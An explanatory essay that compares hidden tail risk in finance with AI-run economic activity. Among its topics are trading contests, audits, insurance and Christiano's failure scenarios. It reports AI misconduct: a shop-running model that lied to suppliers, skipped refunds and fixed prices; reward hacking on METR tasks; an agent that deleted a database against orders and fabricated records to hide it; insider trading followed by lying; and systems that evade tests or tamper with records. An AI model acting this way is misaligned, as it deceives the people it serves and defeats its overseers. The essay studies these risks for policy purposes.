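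In the Alpha Arena competition, which ended on November 3, 2025, the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrencies and let them borrow to increase their bets. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and GPT-5 with $4,126, and the average across the six was about $7,050. The losses were large and visible within weeks. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%, slightly more than ForkLog's balance implies.

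xAI's Grok came fifth in that competition, losing 58%. A newer version, Grok 4.20, won the next season a month later with an average gain of 12%, as ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports. The new version may be better, but two weeks of trading can't establish that. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) points out that nobody can repeat a live test under the same conditions, and that the same model can make drastically different trades each time it runs.

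Each of these short tests would probably miss a strategy that fails rarely. The last column below shows the chance that the original 1%-a-month strategy would get through each test without a crash.

| Test | Length | Chance of no crash |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | just over two weeks | more than 99% |
| Yu and colleagues | 50 trading days | 98% |
| Chen and colleagues | 82 trading days | 96% |
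| Li and colleagues | 20 years | 9% |

The language models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released more capable ones. The results are therefore a weak guide to what current systems would do with options or borrowed money.

### Trading programs that learn to collude

AI traders can also learn behavior that nobody asked for. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which several reinforcement-learning programs had private information about an asset's value. The programs learned to trade less aggressively than they would have under full competition, which kept them from reducing one another's profits. They each earned more as a result, although they could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate.

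In some markets, this happened because the programs learned to punish rivals that traded too heavily. In others, it happened because the programs shared a flaw in how they learned. If an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, a program stopped trying such trades and so did not learn that they were usually profitable.

The second result shows that these programs can overreact to bad luck they have experienced, so a program that has never experienced a crash would have no such reaction to crashes. It also shows that programs with the same learning method can end up behaving alike without any contact, so their losses could coincide. But the study was about collusion rather than crashes, and it used simple programs in a simulated market.

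Banks could miss such behavior if they check a program only before using it. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) argues that one-time checks are not enough for systems that keep adapting, and lists collusion and market manipulation among the dangers.

### Shops run by AI

Tests of AI-run businesses show more clearly what can go wrong outside financial markets. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500, ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee of $2.

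Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 in cash and goods across five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who took the test. But its worst run ended with $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. Models often failed after a small mistake, such as assuming that an order had already arrived. In one run, Claude decided to close the business and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

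These failures were easy to see because sales stopped, and they cost little because the models could not borrow and had only $500 to lose. A typical seller of crash insurance has failures that are hard to see and expensive.

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In about a month, the model reduced the shop's value from about $1,000 to less than $800. It gave too many discounts and sold metal cubes at a loss. Later that year, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money. But they were still ready to sign a contract fixing the price of a large onion delivery months in advance, until someone pointed out that US law bans trading in onion futures.

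Misconduct appeared as the models became better at making money. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had ended a simulated year with an average of about $8,000, more than any earlier model, again from a start of $500. The instructions had told it to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. The model promised customers refunds it didn't pay, lied to suppliers, and agreed on prices with rival shops. It also showed signs of knowing that the business was simulated, so it might have behaved differently in a real one.

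Of these tests, this one comes closest to hidden tail risk. In a real market, a price-fixing agreement can bring extra profits for years, followed by a very large fine. A score based on the bank balance includes the profits as they arrive, but includes the fine only if the authorities discover the agreement before the test ends. Unpaid refunds are a smaller example, because the balance leaves out what the business owes.

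### One record with three readings

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Reward hacking can make a system's record very hard to interpret, even when evaluators detect it.

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. In June 2026, METR reported time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated.

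Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It cheats in 20 of them, and of the other 80 it succeeds in 40 and fails in 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator leaves out the attempts with cheating, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Since the time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, how the evaluator counts cheating can change the time horizon considerably.

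METR did not consider any of its three figures robust, partly because it had few tasks long enough to test such high values. An evaluator who hadn't noticed the cheating would have seen only the highest figure, which was at least 23 times the lowest. Unlike Lo's investors, METR could examine how the model got its results.

AI systems have also hidden damage after it happened. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent made by Replit that deleted a live database after its user had told it to make no changes. The agent then invented about 4,000 records to cover up the loss, but the user soon found out. This resembles a trader hiding a loss more than a fund hiding a risk, but it shows that an evaluator can't always rely on a system's own account of its work.

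### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses?

Insurers need to know how often AI systems cause harm and how much each incident costs. Trout and colleagues estimated the frequency using two indices. One combines public incident reports, lawsuits and data from AI companies, and the other combines measures of AI use. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index to 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

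The direction of this result was the same in 44 of 45 checks that left out one or two data sources, but its size is much less certain. In the only comparison that used a single company's data for both measures, OpenAI's content-moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%.

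The index also mixes actual harm with attempted misuse that companies blocked. It covers only three years, and businesses have good reasons not to publicize their own AI failures. The lead author works for a company that insures AI risks and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The report discloses these weaknesses.

The evidence that the largest losses are growing consists mostly of examples. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which cost the airline a few hundred dollars. In 2025, a solar company sued Google, claiming that false statements in an AI search summary had cost it contracts worth tens of millions. Families have also sued AI companies over deaths. The final costs of these lawsuits may be much lower than the amounts claimed.

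The largest loss also tends to grow when there are more incidents, even if the average incident is no more dangerous. Suppose the chance that an incident costs more than a certain amount halves whenever that amount doubles. With four times as many incidents, the largest loss will then typically be four times as big. To show that AI risks have become more severe, insurers would need the cost of many individual incidents, including the small ones.

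If incidents per use really fell by 80%, the average cost of an incident would have to rise more than fivefold before losses per use increased. Nobody has published data that could show whether this has happened.

### The missing evidence

As of October 2026, there is no documented case of an AI system hiding a financial risk until it caused a collapse like that of Archegos. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described economic disasters in which systems look successful by every measure until they fail, but these remain hypothetical.

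A direct experiment would let AI systems choose between an honest strategy and one that sells crash insurance, in a market where the researchers know how often crashes occur. The researchers could change the reward and the length of the test, and see which strategy the systems chose and how they described its risks. None of the trading tests above did this, because they had too few crashes or did not let the systems take the relevant positions.

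Real records are also too short, because developers replace their models often. An AI system that had started following the 1%-a-month strategy in January 2025 would have had about an 81% chance of reaching October 2026 without a crash.

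## How well do the financial cases map onto economic activity run by AI systems?

There is no documented case of AI systems causing a collapse by hiding a risk, so the argument that they could rests largely on comparison with human finance. Paul Christiano described the general problem in *What failure looks like* (2019). People can use trial and error to improve anything they can measure quickly, and machine learning lets them try far more strategies than before, but it helps much less with goals that are hard to measure.

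One of Christiano's examples is the difference between a person's wealth on paper and their effective control over resources. Archegos had $36 billion on paper at its peak, but nobody could have sold its positions for that much. Christiano expects people to notice such gaps at first and to improve their measures. But as the economy becomes more complicated, they would need trial and error to improve the measures too, and would again depend on whatever they could measure.

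### Judging an adviser by the account balance

In a more detailed story that Christiano wrote in 2021, AI systems run factories, design products and invest money. People can no longer follow the reasons for an investment, because these depend on strange forecasts about the whole economy, but they can see whether their account balances go up. One AI adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent results without any matching revenue.

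People respond by giving an adviser a large penalty if anyone later discovers a fraud, and by using other systems to audit the auditors. This works for a while, but it favors investments that nobody will ever find suspicious, whether or not they are honest. The checks also become as hard to understand as the work they check. Some AI auditors report that everything is fine, while others, trained to be more skeptical, always report a problem that they can't explain. Eventually machines tamper with the sensors and records that people rely on, and every report still looks good as people lose control.

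Christiano did not offer this as his main forecast. He assumed that it would be harder than he expected to make AI systems do what people want, but also that society would handle AI more competently than he expected. His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. AI systems do work that people cannot judge directly, so people judge it by results.
2. Developers and customers keep the systems with the best results.
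3. Some methods produce good results while creating a harm that the measures miss or record only later.
4. Correcting a measure removes the harmful methods that people have discovered, but not the others.
5. People come to need AI systems to check other AI systems, and they choose the checkers by measured results too.
6. The remaining harms may stay hidden until people can no longer reverse them.

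The financial cases give good support for the idea that judging by results can reward hidden harm. They also include checks that repeated the original mistake, such as the UBS stress tests that treated its mortgage tranches as fully hedged. But they give little support for the last step of Christiano's story, which requires AI systems to control independent records. Madoff controlled the statements he sent to clients, but he could not change the securities depository's records, and a check of those records would have exposed him at any time.

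### Does the reward come before the loss?

The closest financial case is the trader who collects bonuses for six years before the position collapses. Training scores play a similar role for an AI system, because its developers adjust it to make high-scoring actions more likely. A loss after training does not change what the system has learned unless the developers train it again, and by then they may have replaced it with a newer model. The company that sold the system will also have received its money, and the managers who took credit for buying it will have received theirs.

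On the other hand, training can cover far more time than a human career. A program that follows the 1%-a-month strategy through 10,000 simulated years will go through about 1,200 crashes, and its average score will correctly show that the strategy earns nothing. But someone has to put crashes into the simulation at a realistic frequency, and the frequency of rare events is hard to estimate.

Punishment also works differently for AI systems. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of London School of Economics lecture slides, Danielsson (2026) argues that an AI system does not fear jail or a lost bonus. He cites an experiment in which a system told to maximize profits and obey securities law traded on inside information, then lied about it. Penalties during training can still change a system's behavior, but only for misconduct that developers detect.

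AI therefore weakens this condition where developers can simulate the disaster realistically. It probably strengthens the condition for an unprecedented disaster, because models are replaced faster than traders are.

### Can the evaluator see more than the results?

The danger in Lo's second fund came from its trading rule, which even a complete list of its shares would not have revealed. A developer can look for such a rule in an AI system by running a copy through a simulated 1987 crash, and can repeat the test a thousand times with small changes, which an investor cannot do with a human fund manager. The developer can also log every order the system places. These tests and logs make hidden tail risk easier to find in AI systems, provided that someone looks for it.

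Tests are less informative if an AI system behaves differently when it detects them. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that banks never had this problem with their risk models. Nagaraj and Lee work in the Federal Reserve System but present the paper as preliminary and the views as their own.

Logs may also be too long or too complicated for anyone to read, like the prospectuses behind a CDO-squared. A company would then probably use another AI system to summarize them, which raises Christiano's problem again. Danielsson expects something similar in banking, where AI systems could both write the reports that supervisors read and search for ways around the rules. They might find leverage that the rules do not count as leverage, or arrange a portfolio to pass a stress test without reducing its risk.

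Bankers exploited capital rules without AI when they guaranteed conduits that required hardly any capital. Danielsson worries that published rules change slowly, which makes them an unusually good target for a system that can search through many possible arrangements. The most damaging of these arrangements might be legal.

### How many records did the evaluator choose from?

AI developers may choose from thousands or millions of versions of a system during training and testing, many more than Lo's 30 unskilled managers. On Lo's scale, the expected top score is about 2 among 30 candidates without skill, 3.24 among 1,000, and about 4.9 among a million. Versions of the same system tend to have similar results, which would make the effect smaller, but the winner's record would still exaggerate its quality.

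Selection can also favor tail risk when nobody intends to hide anything. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 trading systems for a year. Half of them really beat the safe rate by 0.5% a month, and the other half sell crash insurance with the 1%-a-month strategy. If the crashes are independent, about 443 of these sellers will get through the year without one. A developer who keeps the 500 systems with the highest returns will keep all 443, which will make up 89% of those kept. The systems don't have to understand the risk, just as the managers who mistook luck for talent didn't.

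In the second half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano suggests that training might also produce systems that try to increase their own influence. Such a system would behave well during testing, because good results would bring it more influence. This is a much stronger claim than the one about selection, and the financial cases provide little evidence for it. Human managers wanted money before anyone hired them, whereas it is uncertain how often training would create a desire for influence.

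Unlike hedge-fund investors, AI developers can keep the results of every version they rejected, which gives them the data on failures that statistical corrections require. Customers who see only the finished product lack this data. Overall, AI makes selection stronger, but a careful developer can correct for it more easily.

### Would many systems fail together?

Before 2008, mortgage securities from thousands of lenders all depended on house prices. Nagaraj and Lee expect a similar dependence on a few AI models. Many companies may use agents (AI systems that take actions) built on the same model. A faulty update, or a trick that makes the model ignore its instructions, could then affect all of these companies at once.

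They write the harm from agent *k* as

Lₖ = aₖMB + ξₖ.

Here *B* is 1 if a shared fault occurs and 0 if it does not, *M* is the harm the fault causes, and *aₖ* is the agent's exposure to it. The last term, *ξₖ*, is harm from the agent's own unrelated errors. With many agents, these errors average out to their mean, μ. If the shared fault has probability *p* and the average exposure is 1, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent approaches

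Mp/(1 − τ) + μ,

where 1 − τ is the share of worst cases that the measure covers, and *p* is no larger than this share.

In the paper's example, *M* is 1, μ is 0.15, and the shared fault has a probability of 3%. The fault occurs in three-fifths of the worst 5% of cases, so the limit is 0.6 + 0.15, or 0.75. The average harm over all cases is 0.18. Adding more agents does not reduce the 0.75, just as hiring more managers who sell the same crash insurance does not make a client safer.

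Using different models would help if they failed independently. The table extends the example to a very large number of agents, split equally among models that each have an independent 3% chance of a fault.

| Number of independent models | Average harm per agent in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.32 |
| One for each agent | 0.18 |

Nagaraj and Lee assume a shared fault, so their result cannot show that real AI systems have one. They chose all their numbers for illustration, and they say the main unsolved problem is estimating such numbers from real incidents.

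Danielsson gives reasons to expect few independent models. Only a handful of companies can afford to build the most advanced ones, and even models that anyone can download are trained on much the same data. He expects regulators to use these models as well. If a model fails to detect a danger, the banks and their supervisors could all miss it, and might take their agreement as evidence that the danger does not exist.

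Agents can also pass faults to one another. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a fault dies out if each affected agent spreads it to fewer than one other agent on average. Suppose each spreads it to an average of 0.8 others through shared tools and another 0.4 through persuasive messages. The total is then 1.2, and the fault can reach 31% of all agents. This assumes that an agent persuaded by a message goes on to spread the fault by both routes. A company that checked only the shared tools would find a rate of 0.8 and wrongly expect the fault to die out.

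Even agents built on different models might fail together if they copied one another more in a crisis. Nagaraj and Lee call this a conjecture, and the early evidence is mixed. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), in which language models followed their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals. But models explicitly told to maximize profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable.

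Common exposure is the condition AI most clearly strengthens. Human traders can share a mistaken belief, but they usually differ in experience and in how much they can bear to lose. Copies of one model may differ only in their instructions and the information they receive.

Christiano worries that people who correct small failures well might never see a medium-sized one before a disaster. The financial cases suggest that even seeing a medium-sized failure may not be enough to prevent the disaster. After its loss on Malachite, Credit Suisse still did not replace the same kind of fixed margins at Archegos in time.

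### Losses that capital cannot cover

Nagaraj and Lee argue that capital cannot cover much of the harm that AI agents could do. A dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss from any source, but an agent might expose private records or destroy data, and capital cannot make exposed records private again.

In place of capital, a company can use human review, limits on what an agent can reach, and ways to undo its actions. Unlike dollars, these safeguards are not interchangeable, because spare reviewers cannot undo a deletion. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm, which means making the harmful action impossible for the agent.

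Their example is a customer-service agent that sometimes makes large, irreversible transfers. Each costs at least $50,000, and one happens in about 0.6% of customer sessions. The average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is therefore at least about $30,000. In their simulation it is $148,000, because most of the transfers are larger than the minimum. The company's limit for this average is $2,500, and in the model no amount of review can bring the loss below that.

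This conclusion assumes that review cannot stop any of these transfers. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that prevention is less essential if reviewers can block some of them. Based on their simulated figure, reviewers would have to catch about 98% of the transfers to meet the limit, which is demanding but not impossible for transfers this large.

The example also doesn't illustrate well why capital fails, because the company loses money and its capital could cover the loss. An investment fund run by AI needs capital for the same reasons as any other fund. The argument is much stronger for AI systems that handle medical records or run machinery, where the comparison with finance understates the problem.

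### The objection from principal-agent economics

Economists study how a principal, such as an investor, can get an agent, such as a fund manager, to act in the principal's interest. An agent whom the principal cannot fully monitor can earn an agency rent, a gain beyond the minimum needed to hire the agent. The economist Robin Hanson argues that Christiano's scenario is a principal-agent problem and would require far larger rents than economic research gives reason to expect. Competition might reduce the rents further, because a customer could choose among many similar AI systems.

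Christiano replied that his scenario needs only ordinary rents. People could become richer in absolute terms while AI systems also accumulated wealth. The harm would come later, if the systems used that wealth to gain influence at people's expense or came into conflict with them.

Even if Hanson is right that rents will stay modest, the financial cases suggest that losses could still be large, because an agent's gain does not limit the principal's loss. The trader with six good years would have earned the same bonuses whether the position then lost $100 million or $1 billion.

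Most principal-agent models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they leave out the investor who has never thought of selling puts. Few include an agent more capable than the principal. These gaps make the models weak evidence against Christiano's scenario, but they do not make the scenario likely.

Ben Garfinkel, who also studies risks from AI, has raised the simpler objection that life has kept getting better since the industrial revolution even as people have relied increasingly on imperfect measures. A long good record cannot rule out a rare disaster, but this is true of every good record, including those of honest fund managers. It is therefore a reason to examine how AI systems get their results, not to assume that a disaster is coming.

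### Prices, short sellers and rescues

Financial markets have some protections that other economic activity may lack. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have a reason to look for fraud and publicize it. They could investigate a listed company run by AI. But an AI system that writes software or orders supplies inside a company has no share price of its own, so outsiders cannot bet against it.

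Prices can also be slow to reflect risk, as the cost of insuring subprime securities was in 2006. But when prices did move, they forced banks to recognize losses their models had missed.

Governments and banks can limit a financial collapse by providing money, as they did for AIG and LTCM, but money cannot as easily replace destroyed records or a damaged power station. Rescues also take time, and Danielsson expects AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. If a bank's AI system predicted that official help would arrive too late, it would have more reason to sell immediately.

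AI-run activity may have an advantage over the financial cases, because developers can correct every copy of a model at once, whereas nobody could have changed the beliefs of thousands of mortgage analysts in an afternoon. But developers first have to notice that something is wrong, and a mistaken correction would spread just as quickly.

### How reliable is AI in a crisis?

Danielsson's main objection to relying on AI in finance is that "when AI is needed the most, it knows the least". Crises are rare, and nobody knows in advance how other firms and governments will react. He describes banks as maximizing profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and trying only to survive on the remaining one. An AI system can learn a lot from the ordinary days, and its good results on those days make people trust it more, so they may trust it most just before its worst failure.

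People also had little experience of crises like the one that began in 2007, but the analysts at Lehman could still imagine a fall in house prices that was missing from their data. A language model could probably write a similar scenario if asked, but a trading program that has learned only from past prices could not. How AI compares with human judgment therefore depends on the kind of system and on whether anyone uses its warnings.

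AI could also calm a crisis. Danielsson notes that if the systems classify a shock as minor, they may hold their positions or buy, which supports prices. The danger comes when they sell, because the first to sell gets the best price. If every bank that financed Archegos had used an AI system as quick to sell as Goldman Sachs was, the price would have fallen sooner, and some banks would still have sold too late.

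## Which financial remedies could be carried over to AI systems?

Five financial remedies might work for AI systems, and the table ranks them by how well the financial cases support each one. One of them is position reporting, which would have given the banks that financed Archegos, or their regulators, its total positions. The banks needed that information more than they needed to sell quickly.

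| Remedy | Evidence for it in finance | Evidence against it | Use on AI by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position reporting | One call to a depository could have exposed Madoff | Summary reports can miss a seller of crash insurance | Partial lists |
| Reverse stress testing | A JPMorgan estimate nearly matched the London Whale's losses | The bank dismissed the estimate | Similar tests of single systems |
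| Outside assessment | Private firms that checked Madoff's claims stayed away | Agencies that banks chose and paid overrated mortgage CDOs | Laws and pledges, with the first required audits in 2028 |
| Insurance | Reinsurers hold capital against hurricanes | AIG could not meet its cash demands | Early, inconsistent policies |
| Delayed reward and liability | British banks took less risk after new pay rules | Rare losses often arrive after the delay ends | Lawsuits, but no training on outcomes from many years later |

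### Registers of agents and models

A position report for AI would list the agents a company runs, the model each agent uses, what each may do without approval, and how much damage each could cause before anyone stopped it. Suppose 300 companies each let an agent pay out up to $2 million a day, and 200 of these agents use the same model. A fault in that model could cause those agents to wrongly pay out $400 million in a day, although no company would report more than $2 million.

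Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build their agents. This suggests a large shared exposure, but it doesn't show which payment firms or hospitals would fail together. Trout and colleagues want insurers to track their clients' dependence on these models, and the insurance market Lloyd's of London to track it across its members.

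Kurshan and colleagues propose that financial regulators run software agents that collect anonymized data from many firms and look for collusion or instability. Fully anonymous data could have the same weakness as the public data on swaps, which a bank cannot use to add up its client's bets elsewhere. Regulators would at least need each firm and model to keep the same code in every report.

Existing lists cover much less. From January 2027, large AI developers must file a disclosure statement in Illinois. The engrossed bill on the Illinois General Assembly website, an earlier version of the final law, requires the state to publish a list of these developers but does not require information on who uses their models. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) mentions an older California law that required an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. Neither list covers private companies'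 agents.

A register wouldn't reduce the risk by itself. Nagaraj and Lee argue that reducing it requires limiting dependence on any single model before a fault occurs. They also expect companies to spend too little on prevention, because some of the benefit goes to others the fault would have affected. A register would show regulators where limits were most needed, but it would also show attackers which model to target, so regulators might have to keep parts of it secret.

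### Starting from the failure

In an ordinary stress test, a firm starts with an event, such as a 20% fall in house prices, and calculates the loss. In a reverse stress test, the firm starts with a loss that would ruin it and works out what could cause that loss. British regulators made banks and insurers run reverse stress tests after the 2008 crisis.

Suppose a bank like UBS holds $50 billion of mortgage tranches, all protected against the first 3% of losses. It would lose $10 billion if their prices fell by 23%. Staff who had treated the tranches as fully hedged would have to explain why prices could not fall that far, but they would not need to estimate the probability of a crash.

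A company could test an AI purchasing agent in a similar way:

1. Choose an outcome that the company could not survive, such as sending $5 million to a false supplier.
2. Use people and other AI systems to invent thousands of messages, prices and faults that might cause it.
3. Run a copy of the agent in each situation and record which ones lead to the payment.
4. Remove the permission that made the payment possible, and search again.

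Developers already do something similar called red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers conduct or require red teaming and, where it applies, chaos testing, which means breaking parts of a system on purpose to see how the rest responds. They also want regulators to commission scenarios of AI catastrophes. Scenarios that cover many companies would be the most useful for assessing risks that companies share, but these are still mostly proposals.

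People can ignore the findings of a reverse stress test, as they ignored the Lehman analysts' meltdown scenario. A company could reduce this danger by deciding before the test which findings would force it to withdraw an agent. A test that finds nothing is also weak evidence that the agent is safe, because the testers may have overlooked the same possibility as the designers.

### Who chooses the auditor?

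Illinois has the only American law that requires independent audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The audits apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, each of these developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own published safety framework.

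The developer chooses and pays the auditor, much as banks chose and paid rating agencies. Under the engrossed bill, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient, and the audit clause does not stop a developer from replacing a strict one. Shopping for a lenient auditor would be easier to notice than shopping for ratings was, because the developer has to publish a report every year.

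The published report can leave out trade secrets and security details, and DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, those fines equal 0.2% and 0.6% of yearly revenue.

The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, if the model helped to make a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The engrossed bill excludes losses in share value. An AI fund that secretly sold crash insurance could therefore pass the audit.

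NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York removed a similar audit requirement from its own AI law after negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence.

California passed two audit laws in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) lists Fathom, an AI policy group, as the bill's source. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary, and no developer has to hire an assessor.

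Under an early version of SB 813, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Developers therefore have less reason to shop for a lenient assessor, but also less reason to hire one at all.

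The other law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register starting in January 2029. Registered auditors cannot assess their own work. Individual auditors cannot discuss employment with a company while auditing it, but they can join it as soon as the audit ends, because lawmakers dropped a proposed 12-month wait. Accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

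A state could use such a register to assign auditors to AI developers, rather than letting developers choose their own. The US Senate once proposed a similar system for rating agencies. Neither Illinois nor California has adopted one for AI.

Federal policy relies on companies' promises. On September 29, 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, so companies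 could choose their own auditors and methods.

The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, but it had not published it by September 9, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for its release. Outsiders cannot judge how demanding a review is without knowing what it involves.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company could see failed tests and rejected versions that a yearly audit might miss. But if the company can choose or dismiss them, they may hesitate to report bad news.

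### Pricing a loss that nobody has seen

An insurer has a reason to be stricter than an auditor, because the insurer pays if its judgment is wrong. Trout and colleagues propose a system in which insurers would share data on incidents, agree on standards, test AI agents before insuring them, and monitor them afterwards. They compare this system to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. They believe companies could buy AI coverage worth billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry cooperates.

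Many insurers already cover AI risks without charging for them, because older policies neither mention nor exclude AI. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their clients managed AI risks adequately, while only one in five businesses said they had mature controls for autonomous agents.

Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, but AI changes too quickly for this to work well. Trout and colleagues suggest also using test results, and adjusting the premium for an agent's design and safeguards. If an agent completes 10,000 realistic test tasks without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, at the 95% confidence level. If it then performs a million tasks a year and each failure costs $5,000, the insurer should allow for losses of up to $1.5 million a year. With a million successful test tasks, the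 figure falls to about $15,000.

This calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests and at work, and that failures are independent. It is of little use for estimating the risk of a fault that hits many clients at once. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of coverage to each of 400 companies that use the same model. A fault that led to full claims from all of them would cost the insurer $4 billion. The table shows the yearly cost per client.

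| Part of the premium | Cost per client |
|---|---|
| Expected loss, if the fault has a yearly probability of 0.2% | $20,000 |
| Expected loss, if the probability is 1% | $100,000 |
| Keeping $4 billion available, at 5% a year above the safe rate | $500,000 |

The insurer can therefore be very uncertain about the probability and still know that most of the premium will pay for keeping enough money available. It can reduce that cost by using the same capital to cover unrelated disasters, or by passing some of the risk to other investors.

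An insurer without enough capital would resemble Lo's fund. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude shared risks they cannot yet insure, such as failures at the companies that provide the models. This would protect the insurers but leave their clients uninsured against the failures that would hurt the most clients at once.

Proposed remedies for the largest disasters include catastrophe bonds, government support and a mutual for leading AI developers. A mutual is an insurer owned by the companies it covers, so it might have trouble raising money after a disaster that damaged all its members. Government support would solve this problem, but could make members less careful.

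### Waiting for the outcome

Developers could also judge a system by results checked long afterwards. A purchasing agent that saves money by buying cheap parts would get a low score if the parts broke two years later. Christiano's fictional AI adviser faces a similar delayed penalty for fraud.

The main drawback is delay. Trout and colleagues say the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months. If that continued, it would increase 64-fold during a two-year wait, and the system that chose the parts would be obsolete. Developers could instead train on quick scores, then check a sample of old decisions to see whether those scores had predicted the later results. This check would improve the next system, even if it came too late for the one that made the decisions.

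Long delays also make it harder to tell which decision caused a loss, and they still miss rare events. If a disaster happens once in 20 years on average, a one-year wait has a 5% chance of including it and a four-year wait has a 19% chance.

Liability removes the need to choose a waiting period of a few years. A developer that must pay for harm whenever it appears faces something like a clawback of its earlier profits, though the law usually sets a deadline for suing. The Illinois law gives victims no new right to sue, but the engrossed bill leaves their existing rights in place.

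A lawsuit can recover only what the developer and its insurers have. If an uninsured company worth $1 billion causes $10 billion of harm, other people bear at least $9 billion of it. The company also has little reason to care whether the harm is $10 billion or $100 billion. Lawmakers could require developers to buy insurance or deposit money in advance, but a deposit would also burden careful developers, as it did the skilled manager in Foster and Young's example.
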